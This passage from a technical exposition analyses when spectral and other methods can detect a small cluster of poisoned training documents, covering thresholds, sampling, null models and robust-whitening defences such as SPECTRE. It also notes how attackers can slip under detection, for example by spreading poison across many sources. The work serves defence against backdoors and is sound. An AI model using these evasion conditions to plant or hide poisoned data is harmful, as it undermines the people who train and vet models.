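A searcher can estimate the within-cluster cosine c more easily than ρ, for instance from a few known poisoned documents. Since c = ρ/(ρ + p), the ratio c/(1 − c) equals ρ/p. Dividing the condition by p gives, for a small cluster,

$$\frac{kc}{1-c}>\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

For n = 1,000,000, p = 10,000 and k = 250, the right side is 10. The ratio c/(1 − c) must exceed 0.04, so c must be at least 0.038, and ρ must be above 400. Cosines between unrelated examples have a typical magnitude of about 0.01, so cluster members must be about four times as similar to one another as unrelated examples are by chance.

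The same 250 examples in a larger collection need a stronger signal:

| Examples searched (n) | ρ must exceed | c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 127 | 0.013 |
| 1 million | 400 | 0.038 |
| 20 million | 1,789 | 0.15 |
| 100 million | 4,000 | 0.29 |

The required ρ grows with the square root of n, so a collection 20 times as large needs a ρ about 4.5 times as large. This matters for backdoors because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes with the size of the dataset. A cluster of 250 examples with ρ = 600 shows in the spectrum of a collection of a million, but the same cluster stops showing once the collection passes 2.25 million.

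Random projection and sampled weight settings also raise the threshold for c, because they lower p without changing c. With the gradients projected to 2,500 dimensions, p falls from 10,000 to 2,000, and a cluster of 250 in a million needs c above 0.082 instead of 0.038. With a loss kernel built from 400 independent weight settings, the same cluster needs c above 0.17. If storage is limited, the options are to project to fewer dimensions or to search fewer examples. Cutting the dimensions to a fifth multiplies the required ρ, measured before projection, by √5, or about 2.2, and so does searching a random fifth of the data, for reasons given below.

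### Below the threshold

A cluster below the threshold still adds variance ℓ along Δ, but Δ is now a mixture of thousands of noise eigenvectors, each contributing a tiny share. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that, in the limit of large matrices, the leading eigenvector is then at right angles to Δ, and the corresponding list of scores for the examples is at right angles to the true membership list. Running k-means on these scores will still return groups, but the groups will reflect noise.

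In a finite matrix the alignment is not exactly zero. In the worked example with ρ = 200, which is half the threshold, cluster members differ from the background by roughly 0.3 noise standard deviations along the leading eigenvector. This difference is far too small to pick out 250 examples from a million.

Close to the threshold, the change from undetectable to detectable is gradual in a finite matrix. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) found that finite matrices can keep a detectable alignment with the signal in a region below the theoretical threshold. In the matrices it studied, the alignment jumps at the threshold, whereas here it rises smoothly from zero, but both cases should have some range where the change is gradual. In the worked example, this range should cover values of ρ within about 5% of 400.

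A cluster may also show in an eigenvector other than the first. *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) studies matrices whose entries depend on the positions of random points, a family that includes many non-linear similarity measures. In these matrices, a signal below the threshold can already be present in a lower-ranked eigenvector, and a search that keeps only the first will miss it. Inspecting a few dozen leading eigenvectors instead of one adds little computation.

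### Just above the threshold

Above the threshold, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix is an estimate of the direction Δ. Baron gives its squared cosine with the true direction as

$$\frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+\gamma/\ell}$$

and the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi simplifies to the same expression. It is zero at the threshold and approaches 1 as the signal grows.

If ρ is 600 in the worked example, which is 1.5 times the minimum, then ℓ is 0.15, γ/ℓ² is 0.44 and γ/ℓ is 0.067, so the squared cosine is 0.56/1.067, or 0.52. The estimated direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the true one, an error of about 44 degrees. The searcher scores an example by projecting it onto the estimated direction. Members would be √600, or 24.5, noise standard deviations from the background along the true direction, and 0.72 times as far, or almost 18, along the estimated one.

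The largest of a million draws of Gaussian noise is typically about 5 standard deviations. A cut at about 9 standard deviations, halfway between the background and the members, would therefore separate the two groups with essentially no mistakes, despite the 44-degree error.

There is a second way to get this figure. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give the squared cosine between the estimated and true membership lists:

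$$\frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+1/\ell}$$

At ρ = 600 this is only 0.07, but it is concentrated on 250 entries, while the remaining 0.93 is spread over a million. The average member's entry is 0.017, 18 times the typical noise entry of 0.00096. The low overall cosine is therefore a poor guide to whether the members can be identified. The two calculations agree exactly.

The table gives the same quantities for other values of ρ. The second column is the distance between the cluster's eigenvalue and the top of the noise at 1.21.

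| ρ | Eigenvalue above the noise | Squared cosine with true direction | Members' average score, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 0.00006 | 0.04 | 4.2 |
| 450 | 0.0014 | 0.19 | 9.3 |
| 500 | 0.0050 | 0.33 | 12.9 |
| 600 | 0.017 | 0.52 | 17.7 |
| 800 | 0.050 | 0.71 | 23.9 |

The top noise eigenvalue varies randomly between datasets, by about 0.00024 here according to the scaling in Baik et al. The cluster's eigenvalue clears the noise by about 70 times that amount at ρ = 600, which makes it easy to detect, but by only a quarter of that amount at ρ = 410, where it is indistinguishable from noise. A margin of five or six times the variation requires ρ of about 450. The theoretical threshold of 400 is therefore slightly optimistic, and the first row of the table is only a rough guide because it falls in the range where random variation can hide the cluster.

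A cautious detection rule can cost much more than this. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, planted a signal in simulated data with p/n = 0.191, where the threshold for the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is 0.44. With the margin they required, they flagged the signal only when the ratio reached about 0.96. (They also report that activations from trained networks don't follow the Marčenko–Pastur law, so real noise needs its own measurement.)

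Checking the scores as well as the eigenvalues recovers some of that loss, because a short list of extreme scores is stronger evidence than a slightly raised eigenvalue. At ρ = 450, the eigenvalue is barely above the noise, but the leading eigenvector gives 250 examples scores of around 9 standard deviations, while noise alone would rarely produce a score above 5.

### Small clusters are hard to detect and easy to name

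Detecting a tiny cluster is therefore harder than identifying its members. A cluster of 250 members shows in the spectrum only once each member lies about 20 standard deviations from the background along the true direction. At that separation, even a rough estimate of the direction makes the members easy to identify.

A large cluster, by contrast, may show in the spectrum even when its members are hard to identify. If the million examples divide into two equal halves, k(1 − k/n) is 250,000 and the threshold for ρ is 0.4. At that threshold, the halves are 0.63 standard deviations apart, and even someone who knew the exact direction between them would put about 38% of the examples in the wrong half. Much of the theory of community detection concerns cases like this, which is why so much of it is about guessing labels slightly better than chance.

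The changeover is gradual. A cluster of 1,000 in the same collection becomes visible at ρ = 100. Its members are then 10 standard deviations away and still easy to identify once the eigenvector is reasonably accurate. A cluster of 10,000 becomes visible at ρ of about 10, when its members are only about 3 standard deviations away, so many can be confused with outsiders.

### The Kesten–Stigum threshold in graphs

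Graph theory has its own version of the BBP transition. Suppose a random graph on n points hides one community of k points. It joins each pair inside the community with probability a and every other pair with a lower probability b. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, define the signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\frac{k^2(a-b)^2}{(n-k)\,b}$$

The Kesten–Stigum threshold is the point where this ratio equals 1. The numerator is the square of the number of extra edges a member has because of its fellow members. The denominator is roughly the variance of the number of edges it has by chance. Hajek and colleagues proved that linear message passing, which works much like power iteration for finding an eigenvector, recovers the community above the threshold and does no better than guessing below it.

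In a similarity matrix, the extra similarity between two members is c instead of a − b, and the variance of a chance entry is 1/p instead of b. For a small cluster the ratio becomes

$$\frac{k^2c^2p}{n}$$

Setting it to 1 gives kc = √(n/p), which is the BBP condition without the factor 1 − c. This is only an analogy, because the graph's edges are independent and the entries of a similarity matrix are not. The dependence changes the spectrum substantially. In the worked example, a matrix of independent entries with variance 1/p would have noise eigenvalues up to about 20, while the similarity matrix has 10,000 noise eigenvalues between 81 and 121 and the rest are zero. In both cases, the cluster separates from the noise when its contribution passes 10.

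The Kesten–Stigum threshold first appeared in Kesten and Stigum's work on branching processes. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) trace its later history in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*. In 2011, Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová conjectured that efficient algorithms can recover communities above the threshold but not below it. Two equal communities with edge probabilities a/n and b/n are above the threshold when (a − b)² > 2(a + b).

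When there are many communities, their size determines whether the threshold limits efficient algorithms. Chin and colleagues studied graphs with q equal communities. When q is well below √n, so that each community has well over √n members, they showed that low-degree polynomials, a broad class of efficient algorithms, fail below the threshold. This is evidence that the problem is hard there. For q well above √n, the same group found an efficient algorithm that works below the threshold. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities* (2025) points out that this algorithm was for sparse graphs, in which each point has few edges, whereas a similarity matrix is dense.

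*Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) found a similar divide for vectors in isotropic noise, the setting of this section. For clusters of equal size with more than √n members, its lower bound for low-degree polynomials has the same form as the BBP threshold, √(np)/k. For smaller clusters, the bound stops rising with n and stays near √p, apart from logarithmic factors. A cluster of 250 in a million is smaller than √n, which is 1,000. The BBP threshold still limits what the leading eigenvectors can show, but other efficient methods may detect such a cluster below that threshold.

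### Why random samples hide small clusters

A similarity matrix for a million examples has a trillion entries. Searching a random sample reduces that number but makes a small cluster harder to find. If the sample keeps a fraction f of the examples, k is multiplied by f and √n by √f, so the required ρ rises by a factor of 1/√f. A random tenth of the worked example has 100,000 examples, about 25 of them in the cluster, and ρ must exceed 1,265 instead of 400. Searching all ten tenths separately doesn't help, because the cluster is below the threshold in each.

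Baron's notes give the same result as a minimum sample size. Random sampling doesn't change the cluster's share of the data, so ℓ stays the same, and the signal separates only if the sample contains more than p/ℓ² examples. For ρ = 600, this is about 445,000. A search of the full million examples would therefore find the cluster easily, but a search of a random 400,000 would probably miss it.

*Scalable and Robust Community Detection with Randomized Sketching* (Rahmani, Beckus and colleagues, 2018) analyses a method for graphs that clusters a random sample of points and then assigns the remaining points to those clusters. Its guarantee needs a sample that grows with the square of n/k, where n is the number of points and k is the size of the smallest cluster. For a cluster of 250 in a million, that square is 16 million, more than the whole collection, even before constants and logarithmic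 factors. Sampling points with few connections more often reduces the sample needed, because small clusters then appear in the sample at a similar size to large ones. This works in the paper's model because every point belongs to some cluster, so members of small clusters have fewer connections. Poisoned documents scattered through ordinary text would not have noticeably fewer connections, since most of their connections are accidental, like those of other documents.

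If the searcher has the vectors themselves and p is smaller than n, they can save memory by using the covariance matrix instead of the full similarity matrix. The 10,000-by-10,000 covariance matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues up to scale, holds 100 million entries instead of a trillion, and takes one pass over the data to build. Projecting each example onto the covariance matrix's leading eigenvectors then gives the scores.

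If only pairwise similarities are available, the searcher can keep every example and compute the similarities for a random selection of pairs. Couillet, Chatelain and Le Bihan (2021), in *Two-way kernel matrix puncturing*, compared this with subsampling the examples, for two equal clusters and 100 times as many examples as dimensions, the same ratio as in the worked example. Solving their threshold equation for that ratio shows that keeping a random 10% of the pairs raises the required signal by about 4%, while keeping a random 10% of the examples raises it by a factor of 3.2. Keeping 1% raises it by about 84% for pairs and by a factor of 10 for examples. Dropping pairs loses less because the full matrix is highly redundant when n is much larger than p. In the worked example, a trillion similarities all come from a million vectors of 10,000 numbers. However, their proof assumes clusters much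 larger than √n, so it doesn't cover 250 examples in a million, and the method should be tested on a planted cluster before anyone relies on it at that size.

### Searching where the cluster is concentrated

Discarding examples helps if the discarded ones are mostly background. Suppose a subset contains a fraction f of all the examples and a share h of the cluster. Replacing n by fn and k by hk in the threshold changes the required ρ by a factor of

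$$\frac{\sqrt{f}}{h}$$

The subset is easier to search than the whole collection when h is greater than √f. In a random sample h equals f, so the search always gets harder. At the other extreme, the subset holds the whole cluster, so h is 1 and the search gets easier.

Splitting the data by class or source can come close to that. Attackers of image classifiers often give every poisoned example the same label, so a search within that class would cover the entire cluster. Text collections divide naturally by website, language or supplier. If one source supplies 10,000 of the million examples, including all 250 members of the cluster, the required ρ falls from 400 to 41. The cluster from the running example, with ρ = 100, would then show clearly in the source's spectrum, though not in the full collection's, and its members would score about 7.7 standard deviations above the background. Centring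 within the source also removes whatever its documents have in common, which would otherwise add a large eigenvalue.

A source with 1% of the examples is worth searching separately if it holds more than 10% of the cluster. If it holds half the cluster, the required ρ falls to about 80. But if an attacker spreads the 250 documents evenly over 100 equal sources, each source contains two or three of them and the required ρ rises to about 4,000. Since the searcher doesn't know how the attacker distributed the documents, it makes sense to search both the whole collection and each of its natural divisions.

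The same factor measures how much a filter helps. A filter that keeps 10% of the clean examples and 60% of the poisoned ones multiplies the required ρ by 0.53, lowering it from 400 to about 210. It also discards 100 of the 250 poisoned examples, but the searcher can recover them later by projecting the full collection onto the direction found in the filtered one.

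## Measuring the noise in real data

The threshold for ρ assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, but in real networks it isn't. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang examined the inputs to three layers of a small classifier on each of five image datasets. For each of the 15 sets of inputs, they compared the second-largest eigenvalue with the noise edge, the highest eigenvalue that evenly spread noise should produce. The two agreed to within 1% in simulated data, but in the real data the second eigenvalue was 5.3 to 73 times higher than the edge. Zhang and Wang conclude that the ideal threshold has no calibrated null on real activations, so it is unknown how often clean data would cross it.

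### Unequal variances, long vectors and duplicates

Unequal noise variances can raise the threshold substantially. Zhang and Wang simulated this with four times as many examples as directions. When the noise had the same variance in every direction, a signal separated from it once the signal's variance was about half the noise variance. When the noise variances fell off as a power law, the signal's variance had to be about 2.2 times that of the strongest noise direction.

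Other irregularities produce eigenvalues that look like those of clusters. In the earlier example of 250 members among a million examples, with p = 10,000 and ρ = 600, the cluster's eigenvalue is 1.227 and the noise edge is 1.21. A single example whose vector is four times the usual length also produces an eigenvalue of 1.227. Normalising the vectors to the same length fixes this.

Duplicates remain a problem because copies of a document share their noise as well as their signal. Sixteen exact copies, or about 18 near-copies with cosines of 0.9, are enough to match the cluster's eigenvalue. Any licence notice or cookie banner that appears more often than that will outrank 250 poisoned documents. The searcher should keep one copy of each text before computing eigenvectors, and record how many copies there were, since a repeated document could be the poison.

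### When the cluster is the 300th eigenvector

Real data also contain many genuine clusters that nobody is looking for. The ImageNet loss kernel of Adam and colleagues, for example, has separate groups for primates, birds, insects, musical instruments and vehicles.

A small cluster's rank in the spectrum depends on kρ, which is 150,000 for the 250 poisoned documents. A topic with 3,000 examples ranks above them once its ρ exceeds 50, which corresponds to a within-topic cosine of only 0.005. Suppose the collection has 299 topics of 3,000 examples, each with ρ = 200. Their eigenvalues are all around 1.6. The poisoned cluster's eigenvalue, about 1.22, is still above the noise edge but ranks 300th, so a search that stops at the 50th eigenvector will find only topics.

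Tests on code models are consistent with this. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned the data for models that summarise Python functions. They scored each example by its position along the leading eigenvectors, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 15%, and retrained. With 1% of the whole dataset poisoned, the backdoor still worked 97.8% of the time on average when they used one to three eigenvectors, but only 10.8% of the time when they used ten to fifty. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, the extra eigenvectors made no clear difference, as one would expect if larger clusters rank higher.

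Computing several hundred eigenvectors is feasible, and the number of extreme scores in each one helps to distinguish them. In the case above, about 3,000 examples have high scores in a topic's eigenvector, compared with about 250 in the poisoned cluster's.

This breaks down when two clusters have similar strength, because their eigenvectors mix. Suppose the collection also contains 250 weather reports with ρ = 640, and that the directions of the two clusters have a cosine of 0.1. The clusters add variances of 0.16 and 0.15, and the overlap between them is 0.1 × √(0.16 × 0.15), or 0.0155. The angle θ through which the eigenvectors mix is given by

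$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\times 0.0155}{0.16-0.15}=3.1$$

so θ is 36 degrees. In one eigenvector, the weather reports have entries proportional to 0.81 and the poisoned documents 0.59, so a cut returns all 500 examples and half of them are harmless. In the other, the poisoned documents have 0.81 and the weather reports −0.59. Running k-means on both columns together separates the groups easily, because they lie at right angles in the plane. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues should therefore go into the clustering step as a set.

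### Estimating p from the cosines

The searcher can estimate p from a random sample of perhaps a million pairs, after centring the vectors and removing duplicates. In the ideal model the average squared cosine is 1/p, so the estimate of p is one divided by the sample's average. Natural clusters lower this estimate. If p is 10,000 and 1% of pairs share a topic that gives them cosines of about 0.1, the average squared cosine doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the estimate of p falls to 5,000.

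The median is less sensitive to a few large values. Half of all draws from a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so

$$p\approx\left(\frac{0.6745}{\text{median of }|\cos|}\right)^2$$

and a median of 0.0067 gives a p of about 10,000. If the two estimates disagree, the cosines have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

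Even a correct p doesn't determine the noise edge. Suppose 9,900 noise directions have variance 1 and another 100 have variance 10. The spread of the cosines gives an effective dimension of 5,970. With a million examples, noise spread evenly over that many dimensions, with the same total variance, would have its edge at about 2.1, but the true edge is about 10.2. The estimate of p is good for predicting accidental cosines, but the searcher has to measure the edge separately.

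### Nonlinear similarities

Some searches transform the cosines before clustering, which can change the noise. Kernel random-matrix theory studies matrices built by applying a function to the inner products of random vectors. What matters is how much the function curves over the range of the accidental cosines. Angular similarity, which Michaud and colleagues used, is almost straight there:

$$1-\frac{\arccos x}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{x}{\pi}+\frac{x^3}{6\pi}+\dots$$

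At a cosine of 0.04, the cubic term is 0.03% of the linear term. Centring removes the constant term, so the eigenvectors and the threshold are practically the same as for plain cosines.

The 250 poisoned documents stand out much more clearly if the searcher applies a cut-off, replacing every cosine above 0.03 with 1 and every other cosine with 0. With p = 10,000, about one unrelated pair in 740 passes the cut-off, and most of the resulting noise behaves as if the entries were independent. In a collection of a million documents, the noise eigenvalues then stay below 100. The poisoned documents have cosines of about 0.057 with one another, so nearly all their pairs pass and they produce an eigenvalue of about 250.

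The same cut-off hides a broad, loose cluster. A cluster with 10,000 members and ρ = 15 has almost the same kρ as the poisoned one and is visible in the ordinary spectrum. But its within-cluster cosine is only 0.0015, so its pairs pass the cut-off barely more often than unrelated pairs, and it adds only about 8 to the new matrix.

### Building a null model

A null model measures the noise edge from the data. The usual method, parallel analysis, scrambles the table of vectors to destroy any clusters, finds the largest eigenvalue that remains, and repeats this many times. Eigenvalues of the original data count as signal only if they exceed those found in the scrambled data.

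The searcher must scramble the vectors, not the similarity matrix. Shuffling the off-diagonal entries of a similarity matrix makes them nearly independent. In the million-example case, this lowers the largest noise eigenvalue from 121 to about 20, so all 10,000 of the real matrix's noise eigenvalues would exceed it and be mistaken for discoveries.

| Scrambling method | What it keeps | When it misleads |
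|---|---|---|
| Permute the entries of each column | The values in each direction | Some examples are noisier than others |
| Flip the sign of each entry at random | The size of every entry, in place | Noise entries depend on one another |
| Flip signs in blocks | Sizes, and dependence inside each block | The searcher has the wrong blocks |

Permuting a column moves each value to a random example, which averages the noise over all of them. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example in which half the rows have noise variance 0.1 and half have 0.9. After permutation, every row has an average variance of 0.5, so the null's edge is too low and pure noise appears to contain many components. In another example, with uneven noise and one real component, permutation found eleven components.

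Flipping signs avoids this because a noisy example stays noisy. It also removes most of the cluster's signal. The 250 poisoned documents contribute a singular value of 387 to the table of vectors, which random flips reduce to about 28, while the noise has a largest singular value of 1,100. Hong and colleagues prove that if the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/(T + 1) when the data's singular value must exceed the largest from T flipped copies. Nineteen copies therefore give a rate of at most 5%, and 99 give at most 1%.

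The estimated number of components can depend heavily on the method. On 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths, Hong and colleagues tried ten procedures and got counts from 1 to 1,080. Sign-flipping gave 2 or 4, depending on whether they compared each eigenvalue with the largest eigenvalue of the sign-flipped data or with the one of the same rank. Permutation gave 1 or 133. The true number is unknown, but the plot of singular values supports a small one.

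Noise in text is rarely independent, since pages from one website share a template. Hong and colleagues handle dependence by flipping the signs of a whole block together. In their simulations, this was the only method that found the right number of components at every level of dependence, though they supplied the blocks in advance. For documents, the searcher could treat each source as a block, but if an attacker put all the poison in one source, the flips would leave its pattern intact and the method would count it as noise.

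Strong components cause a different problem, because both kinds of scrambling keep their variance and turn it into noise. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that permutation picks out large components in certain models but misses smaller ones. If one direction, spread evenly over all the coordinates, holds a sixth of the total variance, it raises the scrambled noise edge from 1.21 to 1.45, well above the poisoned cluster's 1.227. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this shadowing and deal with it by deflation, which means estimating the strong component, subtracting it from the data, and testing what is left.

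None of these nulls can distinguish a poisoned cluster from a topic. With 299 topics and one poisoned cluster, all 300 eigenvectors would pass a test against a well-behaved null. The test is still useful for deciding how far down the list of eigenvectors to look.

### How much margin to leave

The measured edge varies between datasets, so a detection rule needs some margin, which makes it miss some signals just above the theoretical threshold. In Zhang and Wang's simulation with a planted signal, that threshold was an amplitude of 0.551, where the signal makes up 30% of the variance in its direction, but their rule flagged the signal only near 0.7, or 49%. An estimate based on where the curves crossed came within a few per cent of 0.551, and the gap shrank as the matrices grew. The theory was therefore right, and the rule needed a stronger signal because of the matrices' finite size and the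 required margin.

Dobriban and Owen suggest that a user might require a component to be 1.05 times as large as noise would produce. In the million-example collection, applying that rule to the eigenvalue raises the required ρ from 400 to about 855. The rule therefore misses the cluster with ρ = 600, whose eigenvalue is only 1.4% above the edge. Repeating the sign flips measures how much the edge varies, so a user can set a smaller margin.

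### Capping heavy entries

Heavy-tailed noise can make a permutation null unreliable. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated tables of 2,000 examples by 400 features with 12 weak components. Permutation found the right number of components every time with normal noise, but never with noise from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values. Replacing each entry by its rank within its column before permuting brought the success rate back to 100%.

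Ranks also helped when strong and weak components occurred together. Permutation failed in all eight of Jha's set-ups of this kind, while the rank version was right at least 92% of the time in six of them and never right in the other two. Jha's results for sign-flipping are hard to interpret because it scored close to zero even with normal noise and equal components, a setting much like the ones where Hong and colleagues found it reliable.

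Capping limits how large any entry can be, and ranking is an extreme form of it. Both remove signal that is in the large entries. When ρ = 600 is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each one shifts by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and ranking changes little. But if the same signal is concentrated in six coordinates, each shifts by 10 standard deviations. A cap at 5 then reduces ρ to 150, and ranking reduces it to about 18, because the top rank in a column is only 1.73 standard deviations above the average rank. Both values are below the threshold of 400, so it is worth running the search with and without a cap.

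Trimming the largest similarities is riskier than capping the vectors. In Adam and colleagues' arithmetic model, only the loss covariances between problems of the same kind were heavy-tailed. The tail therefore came from real relationships, and trimming it would have removed the clusters while leaving the noise in place.

### Whitening with a robust covariance

Whitening rescales the data so that the noise has equal variance in every direction, as the ideal model assumes. But the searcher has to estimate the noise from data that contain the cluster. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples, with variance 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and an attacker adds 125 examples shifted by 6 units along B. The variance along B rises to 1.86, but the leading eigenvector still points along A. Dividing by the clean variances would give 1 along A and 1.86 along B, so the leading eigenvector would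 point along B and reveal the cluster. The searcher has only the measured variances, though, and dividing by those gives 1 along both directions, which hides the cluster.

A robust estimate tries to recover the clean variances by giving little weight to a small fraction of suspicious examples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, built a backdoor defence on this idea. It improved on the method of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which scores examples along the leading eigenvector without whitening. SPECTRE takes the activations of all training examples in one class and keeps the leading directions, up to about 100 of 4,096. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance robustly, whitens the data, and gives each example the score

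$$\tau_i=\frac{h_i^{\top}Q\,h_i}{\operatorname{tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\Sigma-I)}{\|\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

Here hᵢ is the whitened vector, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, including the poisoned ones, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. If whitening worked, Σ is close to the identity matrix I except where the poison adds variance, and Q gives those directions more weight. The score is the squared length of the vector when α = 0, and depends only on the leading direction when α is very large. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, which gives the leading direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no extra variance. A moderate α helps when the poison occupies several directions. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the leading direction alone missed 118 of them, while scoring with α = 4 missed none.

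They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 in each class. Poisoned pictures of trucks carried a trigger and the label "deer". After each defence removed its suspects, they retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of clean images in the class | No defence | Without whitening | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
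| One pixel | 500 | 10% | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 5% | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 2.5% | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 10% | 98% | 98% | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 2.5% | 91% | 92% | 0% |

With 125 one-pixel images, the unwhitened method left the backdoor stronger than no defence did, because it removed clean images instead of poisoned ones.

The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. With the other steps unchanged, SPECTRE found 0 of those 125 images without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* explains that ordinary whitening can fail completely because it makes all directions equivalent, so the leading one is random. That 2022 paper constructs a case where filtering after ordinary whitening raises the share of poison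 in the data.

The right number of directions to keep depended on the attack. Detecting one attack with 500 poisoned images required keeping 55 or fewer, because the clean data had heavy tails in the lower directions that distorted the covariance estimate. Detecting a weaker attack with 31 images required at least 85, because its signal lay in those lower directions. Hayase and colleagues tried each number, removed the suspected images, whitened the data using the remaining images, and kept the number that gave the highest average score. This removed 98% of the poisoned images on average and 87% in the worst case. Fixing the number at 100 removed only 4% in the worst case, and fixing it at 20 removed none.

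These results go beyond what the theory guarantees. The guarantee for the robust estimator assumes normally distributed clean data and requires roughly d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of directions and ε is the poisoned fraction. For 60 directions and 2.5% poison, that is nearly 6 million examples, but each class had about 5,000. SPECTRE also takes the poison rate as an input, which a real defender wouldn't know.

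Later tests of SPECTRE gave mixed results. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), it removed almost all the poison from six standard attacks but failed against attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean activations close together. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets compressed into a few synthetic examples, where it worked on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10.

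Text would be harder than a single image class. The covariance estimate has to include the 299 topics and exclude the poison to raise the poisoned cluster from 300th place. A robust estimator assumes only that some small fraction of the data is suspect, so it may discard examples from a strong topic instead. With 300 directions and 250 poisoned documents in a million, the guarantee would require more than a trillion examples.

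A searcher who has a trusted sample can avoid robust estimation by computing the covariance from that sample and whitening the full collection with it. Whitening reduces the variance from topics that appear in both to the noise level, while the poison keeps its extra variance. Any harmless topic missing from the trusted sample will also stand out.

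## Searching for clusters too small for the spectrum

In a collection of a million examples with an effective dimension of 10,000, a cluster of 250 produces a separate eigenvalue only if its separation ρ exceeds 400. A weaker cluster leaves almost no trace in the leading eigenvectors, but a search that doesn't rely on eigenvectors may still find it.

### Four ways to search, and the signal each one needs

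The calculations below use the simplest model, in which the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction.

The most direct alternative is to compare examples two at a time and look for pairs that are too similar to be accidental. The inner product of two unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of √p, or 100. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. A million examples form about n²/2 pairs, so the largest accidental inner product is about 2√(ln n), or 7.4, standard deviations. Two members of the cluster have an average inner product of ρ. A typical pair of members therefore exceeds every accidental pair when

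$$\rho>2\sqrt{p\ln n}\approx 743$$

The requirement for pair comparison doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. The spectral requirement, √(np)/k, rises as the cluster shrinks, and the two requirements are equal at a cluster size of k = √n/(2√(ln n)), about 135. For a cluster of 100, the spectral method requires a ρ of 1,000, while pair comparison still requires 743.

An exhaustive search would try every possible set of 250 examples, add up the vectors in each set, and divide by √k. For unrelated examples, the squared length of the result averages p, with a standard deviation of √(2p). For the cluster it averages p + kρ. There are at least (n/k)^k sets to beat, and the largest accidental value among that many is about √(2k ln(n/k)) standard deviations above average, so the cluster wins when

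$$\rho>2\sqrt{\frac{p\ln(n/k)}{k}}\approx 36$$

This figure is too low. The largest squared length expected by chance is more than 60 standard deviations above the average, where squared lengths no longer follow a normal distribution. Using their exact distribution and the full number of sets, about 10^1007, raises the requirement to about 52.

Finally, if the searcher already knows the direction Δ from the background mean to the cluster mean, members score √ρ along it on average. The highest score among a million non-members is about √(2 ln n), or 5.3, so a typical member scores higher than all of them when ρ exceeds 2 ln n, about 28.

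| Method | ρ needed | Within-cluster cosine | Does a smaller cluster need a larger ρ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing single pairs | 743 | 0.069 | No |
| Leading eigenvectors | 400 | 0.038 | Yes, in proportion to 1/k |
| Exhaustive search | 36 to 52 | 0.004 to 0.005 | Yes, roughly as 1/√k |
| Known direction | 28 | 0.003 | No |

When a cluster has between about 52 and 400 members, the data contain enough information to identify it, but it can't be found from the spectrum, and no computer could run the exhaustive search. This is a statistical-computational gap, and theorists have studied similar ones for decades.

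### Planted cliques and planted submatrices

The standard example is the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph of n points in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Someone picks k points and joins every pair among them, making them a clique, and the task is to find those points. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 in a graph of a million points. If k is much larger than that, checking every set of k points would in principle detect the planted clique.

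Fast algorithms need far larger cliques. Each point has about 500,000 edges, with random variation of about 500, and belonging to a clique of 250 adds only about 125. Counting edges therefore works only when the clique size k is somewhat larger than √n, which is 1,000 here. Eigenvector methods work down to about √n. According to the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n) can find cliques much smaller than √n, that is, smaller than n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero.

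The conjecture still allows algorithms to find cliques that are smaller multiples of √n. A message-passing algorithm (Deshpande and Montanari, 2015) finds cliques of 0.61√n, or 607 points in a million, in time close to n². It repeatedly updates an estimate of each point's membership using the estimates for the other points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) lowers the size to 0.33√n, or 332 points in a million, in about the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The method counts copies of small patterns, scoring each copy by multiplying together +1 for every edge present and −1 for every edge missing. In a random graph the scores cancel on average, but every copy inside the clique scores +1. Counting tree-shaped patterns gives the same limit as message passing, and counting patterns with more loops finds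 smaller cliques.

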